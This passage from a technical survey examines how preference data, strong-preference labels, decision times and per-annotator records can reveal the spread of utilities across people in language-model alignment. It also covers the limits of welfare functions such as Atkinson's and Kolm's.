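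Benchmark accuracy mostly tests the means. The only direct test of the variances was a simulation with known utilities, in which the anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations. It outperformed the version without anchors even when Fang and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

In another experiment, the best of up to 64 responses was selected by a low percentile of estimated utility instead of the mean. If estimated utility is normally distributed, this is the same as maximising risk-adjusted welfare, with $\alpha = 1.28$ for the 10th percentile. Selecting by lower percentiles produced responses that a separate reward model scored higher. But that model gives one score per response, so the result suggests that a variance penalty helps avoid errors, not that it protects people whom the average response serves badly. To measure inequality between people,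 a developer would have to ask a representative sample of them the threshold questions.

### Asking for strong preferences

A developer can also add a threshold to the comparison by asking whether one response is *strongly* better than the other. Ge and colleagues point out that many preference datasets already record strength of preference, and that annotators find it easier to report than a numerical utility. In their model, an annotator of type $\theta$ says yes if $\theta \cdot q \geq \tau$, where $q$ is the difference between the two embeddings and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Types have length 1, as before, and $q$ must now have length 1 too, because a longer $q$ would make more annotators cross the threshold.

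The threshold removes the ambiguity caused by annotators with opposite tastes. In the earlier example of exact opposites, one population is split between the types $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the other between $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. If the developer asks about the direction $(1, 0)$ with a threshold of 0.5, half the first population strongly prefers the first response. Nobody in the second population does, because they care only about length and the responses differ only in accuracy.

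To recover the second-moment matrix $M$, the developer asks each annotator about one random direction and averages $qq^{\top}$, counting it as zero when the answer is no. By symmetry, the average for an annotator of type $\theta$ has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \geq \tau\}\; qq^{\top}\big] = a_\tau\, \theta\theta^{\top} + b_\tau I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The constants $a_\tau$ and $b_\tau$ depend on the threshold and the number of dimensions but not on the annotator. Averaging over the population gives $a_\tau M + b_\tau I$, which the developer can solve for $M$ unless $a_\tau$ is zero. In two dimensions, $a_\tau = \tau\sqrt{1 - \tau^2}/\pi$. This is zero for an ordinary comparison, where $\tau = 0$, and positive for every threshold between 0 and 1.

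Ge and colleagues prove that any threshold between 0 and 1 identifies the first two moments, and that almost every threshold identifies the entire distribution. A threshold of 0.5 is an exception in two dimensions, where a type is an angle $t$. Each annotator then says yes to directions within 60° of their own type, an arc of 120°. The wave $\cos 3t$ completes exactly one cycle in that arc, so its peaks and troughs cancel and the answers contain no information about it. A threshold of 0.51 would make the wave identifiable in principle, but to recover it the developer would have to divide by about 0.004, which greatly magnifies the noise. Every threshold is also arbitrarily close to others that fail for some higher-frequency wave. The result for almost every threshold therefore assumes unlimited data, and the guarantee for the first two moments is more useful in practice.

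The right threshold depends on the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, about 6% of random questions produce a utility difference above 0.5. In 1,000 dimensions, the chance is far below one in a trillion, so every annotator would say no. A threshold near 0.03, the typical difference in 1,000 dimensions, would work much better. By a rough calculation, a developer who used that threshold and counted strong preferences in either direction would need about a quarter fewer annotators than with two comparisons each, even if the two-comparison method used the formula that counts every answer. Each annotator would also answer one question instead of two. This calculation, like the theorem, assumes that annotators make no errors.

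### When people use "strongly" differently

If everyone has the same threshold, the developer can infer it from the share of random questions that get a yes, because that share depends only on the threshold and the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, a share of one third implies a threshold of 0.5.

Annotators probably differ in how strong a preference must be before they call it strong. If these thresholds are unrelated to their tastes, the developer may misjudge the overall amount of disagreement but will still find the right directions of disagreement. If the two are related, the developer can misidentify the source of disagreement.

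Suppose a population has four groups of equal size, with types $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The second moment is 0.5 along each axis. The first two groups use "strongly" freely, with a threshold of 0.71, and the other two use it sparingly, with a threshold of 0.97. A developer who assumes that everyone has the same threshold will infer from the share of strong answers that it is 0.87, and will estimate the second moments as 0.64 along the first axis and 0.36 along the second. Responses that differ in the first coordinate would seem more divisive only because the people who care about it use "strongly" more freely.

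A developer could collect many answers from each person and adjust for their answering habits. But someone who often says "strongly" may have stronger feelings, and the adjustment would then remove part of the inequality the developer wants to measure.

### What decision times reveal

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to learn about utilities from one anonymous choice per person. It starts from the drift-diffusion model, the leading account in psychology of how people choose between two options.

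In this model, evidence for the two responses accumulates as a random walk with a steady drift $v$, equal to the annotator's utility difference. The annotator chooses the first response when the walk reaches a boundary at $b$, and the second when it reaches $-b$. A more cautious annotator has a larger $b$ and waits for more evidence. The probability of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, which falls as the preference gets stronger in either direction.

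The next table applies the model to three populations that ordinary comparisons cannot distinguish. It sets $b = 0.5$, so that the choice probabilities match the usual Bradley–Terry formula, and scales time so that an indifferent annotator takes ten seconds on average.

| Utility differences between B and A | B's win rate | Average decision time | Variance of utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
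| 0 for everyone | 50% | 10.0 seconds | 0 |
| 1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 9.2 seconds | 1 |
| 10 for half, −10 for half | 50% | 2.0 seconds | 100 |

Echenique and colleagues' main result concerns the average utility difference. They derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for a choice that takes time $t$, and count it as positive if the annotator chose the first response and negative otherwise. On the table's scale, a choice made in two seconds has a weight of 8 and one made in ten seconds has a weight of about 0.3. The signed weight equals the annotator's utility difference on average, whatever that difference is. Averaging the signed weights over annotators therefore gives the average utility difference, however preferences vary across the population.

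Computing the weights requires the boundary $b$, which the developer can estimate from how rare very fast choices are. If utilities are linear, regressing the signed weights on the embedding differences then recovers the average annotator type. With unlimited data, this removes the loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues proved can be unavoidable when the developer observes only choices.

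### From decision times to the variance

Echenique and colleagues' theorems cover only the average, but their model also determines the spread. Let $g(t)$ be the probability density of an indifferent annotator's decision times. For an annotator with utility difference $v$, the density is

$$g(t)\,\cosh(bv)\,e^{-v^2 t/2}$$

This integrates to 1 for every $v$. Integration by parts then shows that the average value of $2g'(t)/g(t)$ for that annotator is $v^2$. Averaging the same quantity over all annotators gives the second moment of the utility difference, and subtracting the square of the mean difference gives the variance.

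With linear utilities, the second moment of the difference is $q^{\top} M q$, so a regression across many questions would recover $M$. This method assumes that everyone is equally cautious but, unlike the methods based on comparisons or strong preferences, it doesn't assume that all types have the same length.

The estimate is noisy because a few very fast choices dominate it. Distinguishing the second population in the table from the first at two standard errors takes more than 5,000 annotators. Comparing average decision times takes only about 460 annotators, but the variance can't be determined from the average time alone. Both figures assume that the developer already knows the boundary.

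### Cautious people and long texts

Echenique and colleagues tested their estimator of the average on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They estimated each person's preferences from all of that person's choices, averaged them, and checked how well samples of anonymous choices recovered the average. With 5,000 choices, their estimate was about 4° from the average, while the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at about 6.5°. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same data, found that taking response times into account implied that people discount the future less.

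Both errors are small, and choosing between two amounts of money takes much less reading than choosing between two chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues show how to correct for reading time if it is the same for everyone, but leave random or varying reading times for future work. They suggest treating the difficulty of long responses as an extra feature in the linear model.

Differences in caution are a more serious problem. In the drift-diffusion model, an indifferent annotator who is half as cautious as the rest takes a quarter of the usual time. That is also the average time for a normally cautious annotator with a utility difference of 8, so impatience could be mistaken for a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues prove that when caution varies, their estimate of the boundary converges to that of the least cautious people in the population. They recommend estimating separate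 boundaries for groups that the developer can observe, such as people who used different annotation interfaces.

Economists who analyse yes-or-no choices normally need to make assumptions about the distribution of preferences. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses response times to avoid some of these assumptions, and gives conditions under which the times reveal which of two distributions has the higher mean.

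### Ranking preferences by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of preference strength without assuming a formula that links them to utility. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, then trains the reward model so that its reward differences follow the same order. Because it ranks each person's answers separately, a slow reader does not appear to have weak preferences.

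In simulations, the method matched an ordinary reward model with between 61% and 83% of the data. On MultiPref, the results depended on the source of the strength information:

- Response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and explain them.
- The annotators' own labels, "slightly" or "clearly" better, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.
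- Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points.

Agreement among annotators worked best, but it poorly measures how strongly individuals feel. If two annotators love a response and two hate it, the method treats the preference as weak. The trained model also gives each response only a single reward. Ranking each annotator's answers separately makes the signal more reliable, but it discards any evidence that one annotator cares more than another.

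## Separate utilities for known people or groups

A developer with a long record of each annotator's choices can estimate each annotator's utilities separately, then apply Atkinson's or Kolm's formula to the results. This requires no assumption about how utilities are distributed across people. However, errors in the estimates make annotators look more different than they are. Combining annotators into groups reduces these errors but hides any inequality within a group.

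### Datasets that record who answered

Two public datasets link each judgement to a particular annotator. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models about subjects of their own choice. Participants rated each response with a slider, which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Every rating links to a profile of the participant's background and values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, in which people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses. The table compares both with Anthropic's older data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

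| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links choices to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

*PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to study personalised models and notes that few datasets have the features needed for this. But no two PRISM participants judged the same prompt, so a developer needs something like the linear utility model to compare them. Community Alignment has shared prompts, which allow direct comparisons. It also contains real choices among more than two responses, whereas earlier experiments on such choices had to construct them from ratings and rankings.

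Long records are of little use if the responses are too similar. In a Community Alignment experiment with PRISM's prompts, a language model picked the responses that best fitted each of four cultural outlooks, such as traditional or secular, and models were then fine-tuned on these choices. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models beat the model before fine-tuning only about half the time, even according to the same judge. The win rate rose to between 70% and 90% when a single model wrote four deliberately diverse responses to each prompt. If the responses barely differ in how traditional they are, an annotator's choices cannot reveal how much they value tradition. Community Alignment therefore uses deliberately varied responses.

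### Fitting one person at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated individual utilities from four sets of choices:

- In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, given features such as years of life gained.
- In the food data, 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which recipient should get a donation.
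- In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people faced trolley problems involving two groups of characters, such as children, doctors and pets.
- From Community Alignment, the researchers used 2,387 annotators and reduced each response to 15 features that people can interpret.

They fitted a separate linear utility for each person with the Bradley–Terry model, using only that person's choices. A penalty on large weights prevents extreme estimates for people with few recorded choices.

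| Data | Features | Answers per person | Correct predictions on new choices | Split-half reliability of cross-person effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 480 | 87.8% | 0.90 |
| Food donations | 7 | 45 | 79.5% | 0.46 |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 57 | 74.5% | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 69 | 60.1% | 0.08 |

For the last column, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated, for every pair of people, how much one person's welfare changes when a model's training data include the other person's answers. They did this separately for two random halves of everyone's answers and correlated the results. The halves largely agree for kidney allocation but are almost unrelated for the Moral Machine. This test is demanding because each effect combines errors in several people's utilities, so the utilities themselves are probably more reliable. But reliability is lowest where each person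 gave the fewest answers per feature.

The Moral Machine estimates also overstate how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured their predictions by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes; lower is better. Assigning a 50% probability to each option scores 0.693. The Moral Machine fits scored 1.005, although they predicted most choices correctly. The same predictions with a constant confidence of 60% would have scored about 0.67, so the fitted utility differences were too large overall. Adding a squared term for each feature, which doubles the number of weights, raised the loss to 2.024.

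### How noise imitates inequality

Write annotator $i$'s estimated utility as $\hat u_i = u_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages zero for each annotator and has variance $s_i^2$. Because the errors average zero whatever the true utility is, they are uncorrelated with it, and the two variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u) = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathbb{E}[s_i^2]$$

Recruiting more annotators does not shrink the second term. Only more answers from each annotator do.

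Suppose a developer splits each annotator's answers into two halves, and the estimate from each half is one unit too high or one unit too low with equal probability. Response A is worth 2 to everyone. In the estimates from one half of the answers, it appears worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half, exactly like response B. Averaging the two estimates for each annotator reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. A now appears worth 3 to a quarter of annotators, 2 to half of them and 1 to the remaining quarter. Kolm's formula at $\kappa = 1$ gives this distribution a score of 1.76, although A's true score is 2.

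Multiplying the estimates from the two halves removes the bias. If their errors are independent, then for each annotator

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_i^{(1)}\,\hat u_i^{(2)}\big] = u_i^2 + u_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^{(1)}\big] + u_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^{(2)}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e_i^{(1)}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^{(2)}\big] = u_i^2$$

For A, the four equally likely products are 9, 3, 3 and 1. Their average is 4, which is the true second moment. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of 0.

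| | True variance | Variance of estimates from all answers | Variance from multiplying the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Response B | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With linear utilities, the developer can multiply two estimates of each type vector in the same way and average the results to get the matrix $M$. Ge and colleagues' estimator uses the same principle with only two answers per person, one in each half.

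The bias can be large in realistic data. By a standard approximation for logistic regression without a penalty, the error variance of a person's estimated utility differences, averaged over the questions that person answered, is at least $4d/n$ for $d$ features and $n$ answers. This lower bound is 0.04 for kidney allocation, 0.6 for the food data, 1.1 for Community Alignment and 1.2 for the Moral Machine. For comparison, the true variance of the utility difference between A and B is 1.

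If the errors were normal and had the same variance $s^2$ for every response, they would lower every response's score under Kolm's formula by $\kappa s^2/2$, and the ranking would not change. In practice, errors are larger for responses with features that rarely varied in the questions. At $\kappa = 1$, an error variance of 1 lowers a response's score by 0.5, while a variance of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. The developer may therefore reject an unusual response for treating people unequally when its score is low because there is little data about it.

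### Limits of splitting the answers

Multiplying the halves removes noise, but it can't correct estimates that are wrong on average. For example, a penalty on large weights pulls estimates towards zero. If it shrinks them by 30%, the product of the halves is 49% of the true second moment, and the developer will understate inequality.

Dropping the penalty is often impossible. Half of a typical Community Alignment record contains about 28 answers, and the model has 15 features. Even if someone answered at random, some set of weights would reproduce all 28 answers with about 65% probability. The unpenalised Bradley–Terry estimate would then be infinite, because scaling up those weights would always improve the fit. A developer with records of this length needs fewer features or a method that shares information between annotators.

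Splitting each record in two also recovers only the second moment. The third moment requires three independent parts, the fourth requires four, and Atkinson's formula with a typical $\epsilon$ depends on every moment. It is therefore reasonable to apply the formula directly to individual estimates for data like the kidney choices, which have nearly 100 answers per feature. With shorter records, the developer has to go back to approximations that use the mean and variance.

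### A minimum for every person

Wojtowicz and colleagues use individual utilities to limit how badly a model can treat anyone. They measure welfare relative to a model that picks between two options at random, so a negative value means a person would be better off with random choices. The developer maximises average welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. The solution also maximises a weighted average that gives extra weight to the people the floor protects. Setting the floor as high as possible maximises the welfare of the worst-off person.

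On Community Alignment, both RLHF and maximising average welfare left some people below zero. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare. Most of the decrease came from protecting a small number of people.

Another rule answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. When choices were highly consistent, it distributed welfare more evenly than RLHF in all four datasets. But its average welfare was 16% to 42% below the best achievable, with the smallest gap for kidney allocation and the largest for the Moral Machine.

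Noise affects floors more than averages because the lowest estimate is likely to have an unusually large error. If 2,387 people had the same welfare and their estimates had normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate would typically be about 3.5 standard errors too low. A developer who maximised the lowest estimated welfare might tune the model to suit the person with the least accurate record. Measurement error may also explain why some people appeared to do worse than under random choice, particularly as the Community Alignment records are short.

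### Groups that share a reward

Pooling the answers of similar people provides more data for each estimate. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proposed an early method for doing this without knowing the groups in advance. Like EM-DPO, it alternates between sorting annotators into groups and retraining a model for each group. However, it assigns each annotator entirely to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

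The researchers showed why a single reward model could fail a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

In a larger experiment, with 60 simulated annotators at a time, the method sorted everyone into the correct group within four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model beat the original model by each group's standards. Across three pairs of groups, the win rate for the less satisfied group was between 54.5% and 57.5% with MaxMin-RLHF. With a single reward, it was between 52.0% and 53.7% when the groups were equal in size, and about 45% when one group was ten times as large as the other. The comparison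 with equal groups is fairer, and MaxMin-RLHF has only a small advantage in it. Each test used only 50 prompts, so sampling error could shift a win rate by about 7 percentage points.

*MPO* (2025) criticises the method for being unstable in training and for needing a lot of compute, since it uses several reward models. Another difficulty is that each group's reward has an arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would almost always stop that group from counting as the worst off.

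### Several parties and one welfare function

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that the developer already knows which party, an individual or a group, gave each answer. They use welfare functions from Atkinson's family and focus on average utility, Nash welfare and the utility of the worst-off party.

In the paper's opening example, half the population assigns utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to three alternatives, and the other half assigns 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single reward can't show that the middle alternative is a compromise. With a separate reward for each half, Nash welfare is 0.5 for the middle alternative and 0 for the others.

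Zhong and colleagues add the same positive constant to every party's utilities to make Nash welfare usable, and they acknowledge that the constant's size can change which policy is best. If the compromise were worth 0.45 to each half instead of 0.5, Nash welfare would choose it for constants below about 2, and either of the other two alternatives for larger constants.

Their method also reduces estimation error. It assumes that the parties differ in only $r$ underlying ways, even if the embedding has many more dimensions, and learns these from everyone's answers together. With $M$ parties and $n$ answers from each, the squared error in any party's estimated utility differences is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most a constant times

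$$\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)$$

Fitting each party separately gives an error proportional to $d/n$. With 1,000 dimensions, 2,000 parties and five underlying differences, the shared method's bound is about an eighth as large, ignoring constants. The shared method loses this advantage if people differ in many independent ways, because $r^2$ then becomes too large.

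Zhong and colleagues score each policy by the lowest welfare that is still plausible given the data, rather than by applying the welfare function directly to the estimated utilities. They then choose the policy with the highest score. This method deliberately penalises policies whose effects are uncertain, whereas noise in individual estimates penalises them by accident.

They tested Nash welfare in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. Half the parties supplied between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, depending on the trial, and the other half supplied twice as many. Their method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than separate fits did at every sample size. Separate fits improved with more data, but a single pooled reward remained far from the best policy even with the most data. The simulated parties satisfied the method's assumption because they differed in only three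 ways, so the test doesn't show how well that assumption fits human preferences.

### Different responses for different groups

A developer who knows a user's groups can also serve different responses to different people, as in Brodkey and colleagues' method. The number of comparisons this method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. Guaranteeing the same precision therefore takes ten times as many comparisons overall when the smallest group is 1% of the population as when it is 10%.

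The guarantee improves when members of a group agree. If annotators are fairly consistent, with $\eta = 5$ in the notation used earlier for distortion, the general guarantee is that a group's best achievable average utility is at most 2.5 times the average it gets. Suppose members would average 0.90 if each got a personal favourite, and 0.85 from the best single choice for the group. With enough data, Brodkey and colleagues' sharper bound then guarantees the group an average of at least 0.77, so the ratio is at most 1.10.

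Their coffee experiment also shows that a method can serve the population well but harm a group. It compared six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. Compared with giving everyone a coffee at random, Nash learning for the whole population raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups, and the average ratio for the worst-served group rose from 1.12 to 1.28.

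### Choosing whom to ask

A developer with a limited budget for human feedback also has to decide how to divide it among people, because a model will serve people badly if the training data misrepresent what they want. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses a language model to guess people's preferences and can replace only some guesses with real answers. They define a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels that represent that person in the training data, and combine these utilities with a version of Atkinson's formula.

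The method estimates how wrong each guess is likely to be by comparing it with the predictions of other language models. It then repeatedly asks for the answer that would increase estimated welfare the most. The priority of a question is roughly

$$\text{expected gain in accuracy} \times \text{group weight} \times (U + 0.5)^{-\epsilon}$$

where $U$ is the current accuracy of that person's labels, on a scale up to 1. With $\epsilon = 6$, the highest inequality aversion in their main tests, someone at 0.77 gets about 58% more priority than someone at 0.87. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step rule maximises estimated welfare for a given number of questions.

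They tested it on simulated people from four regions, with real answers for 20% of comparisons. In Africa, for example, average accuracy for the worst-represented tenth rose from 77% to 87%. In all four regions, models trained on the resulting data achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in average predictive accuracy that a full set of real answers would bring. Asking about the comparisons where the original model was least certain achieved 40% to 49% of that improvement.

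Inequality aversion contributed little to these gains. With equal group weights, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 6 improved accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. In a separate test on two regions, changing the welfare settings altered each measure of the trained models' accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Most of the benefit came from finding the labels most likely to be wrong. Accurate labels also don't guarantee good treatment, because a developer may know exactly what a minority wants and still train the model to favour the majority.

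### Inequality inside a group

Welfare functions that use group averages ignore inequality within each group. The law of total variance shows how much they leave out. If $g$ is an annotator's group,

$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(u \mid g)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid g]\big)$$

The first term is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance of the group means. We can derive the law by writing each person's deviation from the overall mean as their deviation from their group's mean plus that group mean's deviation from the overall mean, then squaring the sum and averaging over people. The cross term disappears because deviations from a group's mean average to zero within that group.

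Response B is worth 3 to annotators who like long responses and 1 to those who don't. The table shows what happens when a developer splits the population into two equal groups in different ways.

| Grouping | Group averages | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Kolm, $\kappa = 1$, from group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By taste for length | 3 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.57 |
| By age, if 75% of one group and 25% of the other like length | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
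| By a trait unrelated to length | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

In the last row, response B looks as equal as response A, which gives everyone a utility of 2. Maximising the average utility of the worst-off group has the same weakness. That average is 1 in the first row and 2 in the last, although half the annotators have a utility of 1 in both.

Groups based on people's choices, as in MaxMin-RLHF, should capture more of the inequality than demographic groups, because they reflect the tastes that cause it. But two or three groups can't represent every difference. Brodkey and colleagues' sharper bound includes a term for disagreement within a group, but the term measures lost average utility, not how unequal the members' utilities are.

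Accurate group averages give a lower limit on the variance, while individual estimates that are correct on average tend to overstate it. A developer who keeps annotator identities within each group can improve on both by splitting each member's answers in half, making an estimate from each half, and calculating the covariance between the two estimates across the group's members. This covariance gives the variance within the group without the noise.

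## Whether the recovered spread measures inequality between people

Almost all the feedback that lets a developer estimate the spread of utilities depends on differences between one person's utilities for different responses. A comparison, a choice among three responses, a "strongly better" label and a decision time all reflect how much more an annotator values one response than another. A long record of choices only adds more of these differences. Inequality concerns levels, that is, whether one person is better off than another. To get from differences to levels, a developer has to decide where each person's utility scale starts and how large its unit is.

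### A separate zero for each person

In the running example, response A gives everyone a utility of 2, while response B gives 3 to annotators who like long answers and 1 to those who don't. If we add 2 to both utilities of every annotator who dislikes long answers, they still prefer A by 1, so they make the same choices. But B now gives everyone 3, while A gives 2 to the half who like long answers and 4 to the other half. The table compares three ways to set the zero, with the utilities of those who like long answers listed first.

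| Each person's zero makes | Response A | Response B | Kolm, $\kappa = 1$: A | Kolm, $\kappa = 1$: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A equally good for everyone | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| B equally good for everyone | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| Each person's average over A and B zero | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Everyone's choices are the same in every row, but Kolm's formula ranks A higher in one row, B higher in another, and the two equally in the last. Atkinson's formula at $\epsilon = 1$ also switches from A to B between the top two rows, and it can't be applied to the last row because some utilities there are negative. The last row follows the convention of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who make each annotator's utilities sum to zero.

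If $a_i$ is the constant added to all of annotator $i$'s utilities, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(u_i(y) + a_i\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(u_i(y)\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(u_i(y), a_i\big) + \mathrm{Var}(a_i)$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response has the lowest variance, but the covariance does. The covariance is positive if $y$ suits people whose constants are high, and negative if it suits people whose constants are low. Someone averse to inequality wants to know whether a response favours people who are already better off, and choices between responses don't contain that information. The average utility doesn't have this problem, because the constants shift it by the same amount for every response.

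Comparisons can still reveal the variance of the utility difference between A and B, which is 1 in every row. This variance measures how strongly people disagree about which response is better. People can disagree strongly even when everyone has the same utility under B, as in the middle row.

### The origin of the embedding space

In Ge and colleagues' linear utility model, two comparisons per annotator identify the mean and second moment of types, which give the variance of utility for every response. This seems to avoid the problem, but the model sets everyone's zero through the embeddings, so a response whose embedding is all zeros has a utility of 0 for every annotator. The following example is not from their paper but uses only their definitions.

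Suppose half the annotators have type $(1, 0)$ and half have type $(-1, 0)$. Response P has embedding $(0, 0)$ and response Q has $(1, 0)$. We then shift both embeddings by $(-1, 0)$.

| | Embedding of P | Embedding of Q | Q minus P | Variance of P | Variance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Every comparison and the estimated second-moment matrix $M$ stay the same, because an annotator's answer depends only on the difference between the embeddings. Both responses have an average utility of 0 before and after the shift, so for any positive $\alpha$, P has higher risk-adjusted welfare before the shift and Q has higher risk-adjusted welfare after it.

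More generally, if the developer shifts every embedding by a vector $s$, an annotator of type $\theta_i$ has the utility

$$\theta_i \cdot (\phi + s) = \theta_i \cdot \phi + \theta_i \cdot s$$

The extra term is a personal constant, like the 2 added in the running example. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the types, the variance of the response's utility is $(\phi + s)^{\top} C\, (\phi + s)$. Two comparisons per annotator determine $C$ but give no information about $s$.

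Language model embeddings have no natural origin for this purpose. Developers routinely subtract the average embedding from every text's embedding, which here would make the most typical response look like the most equal one. Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt, so a developer could shift each prompt's embeddings by a different vector without contradicting any of their answers.

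Adding a coordinate that equals 1 for every response would not let us infer the zeros from the data. Each annotator's entry for that coordinate would be a personal constant, but no two responses would differ in the coordinate, which violates Ge and colleagues' assumption that the developer can ask about every direction. Their theorem identifies the whole distribution of types partly because this assumption rules out unknown personal constants.

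### Reference responses, thresholds and ratings

A developer can work around the unknown zero point of each person's utility by measuring that person's gain over a reference response $y_0$, $u_i(y) - u_i(y_0)$. Comparisons can reveal this gain because it is a difference in utility. In the linear model, measuring gains places the origin at the reference response's embedding. The reference might be a refusal, a typical answer from the starting model or, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' work on floors, a random choice between the options.

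However, two people can gain equally and still have unequal outcomes, for example if both ask a medical question but only one can easily see a doctor.

| | Person with a doctor | Person without a doctor | Gains over no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 4 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Advice on self-care | 5 | 5 | 1 and 5 |
| General explanation | 7 | 3 | 3 and 3 |

The advice and the explanation produce the same total utility, but a welfare function that penalises unequal gains ranks the explanation higher, even though the advice would leave both people equally well off. Such a function also favours the reference response, because everyone's gain from it is zero. In the running example, whichever of A and B serves as the reference will show no inequality.

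d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe a well-known welfare function based on gains, Nash's bargaining solution. It multiplies people's gains over a fixed status quo, and it ranks only outcomes that everybody prefers to the status quo. With thousands of annotators, few responses would qualify, since someone will usually prefer the reference.

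A developer who uses thresholds such as "acceptable" and "excellent" does ask people about levels of satisfaction. But a person used to poor service may call a response acceptable when a more demanding person would not, and the developer would then overestimate the first person's satisfaction.

Ratings have the same weakness. *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating reward models, adjusts for annotators using a 0–100 scale differently. It gives each annotator an offset and a multiplier, and pulls uncertain estimates of these towards those of the whole group. This helps predict which response an annotator will rate higher, but it may remove the inequality the developer wants to measure. If one annotator's ratings average 50 and another's average 70, the first may be getting worse responses, in which case removing the offset hides a real gap. But the first may instead be a stricter judge, and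 then keeping the offset creates a gap that doesn't exist.

Brodkey and colleagues measured welfare directly from coffee ratings, so their results depend on the assumption that equal ratings mean equal enjoyment. This assumption may be reasonable for four coffees tasted at one time, but it is harder to believe when people from different countries rate answers about politics.

### Does everyone have the same unit?

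Gains are comparable between people only if a unit of utility means the same for each of them. Researchers build this assumption into their models in different ways:

- Ge and colleagues give every type vector a length of 1, so all annotators have the same overall strength of feeling.
- Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fix the total variance across the population. The normal distribution then determines how many people have strong feelings and how many have weak ones.
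- Brodkey and colleagues, like most users of the Bradley–Terry model, assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. One unit is then the utility difference at which a person picks the preferred response 73% of the time.

The last assumption is that annotators who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. If annotator $i$ has a personal consistency parameter $\beta_i$, the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is $\sigma\big(\beta_i(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big)$, so choices identify only the product of $\beta_i$ and the utility difference. Someone who picks the preferred response 88% of the time may have either twice the utility difference or twice the $\beta_i$ of someone who picks it 73% of the time.

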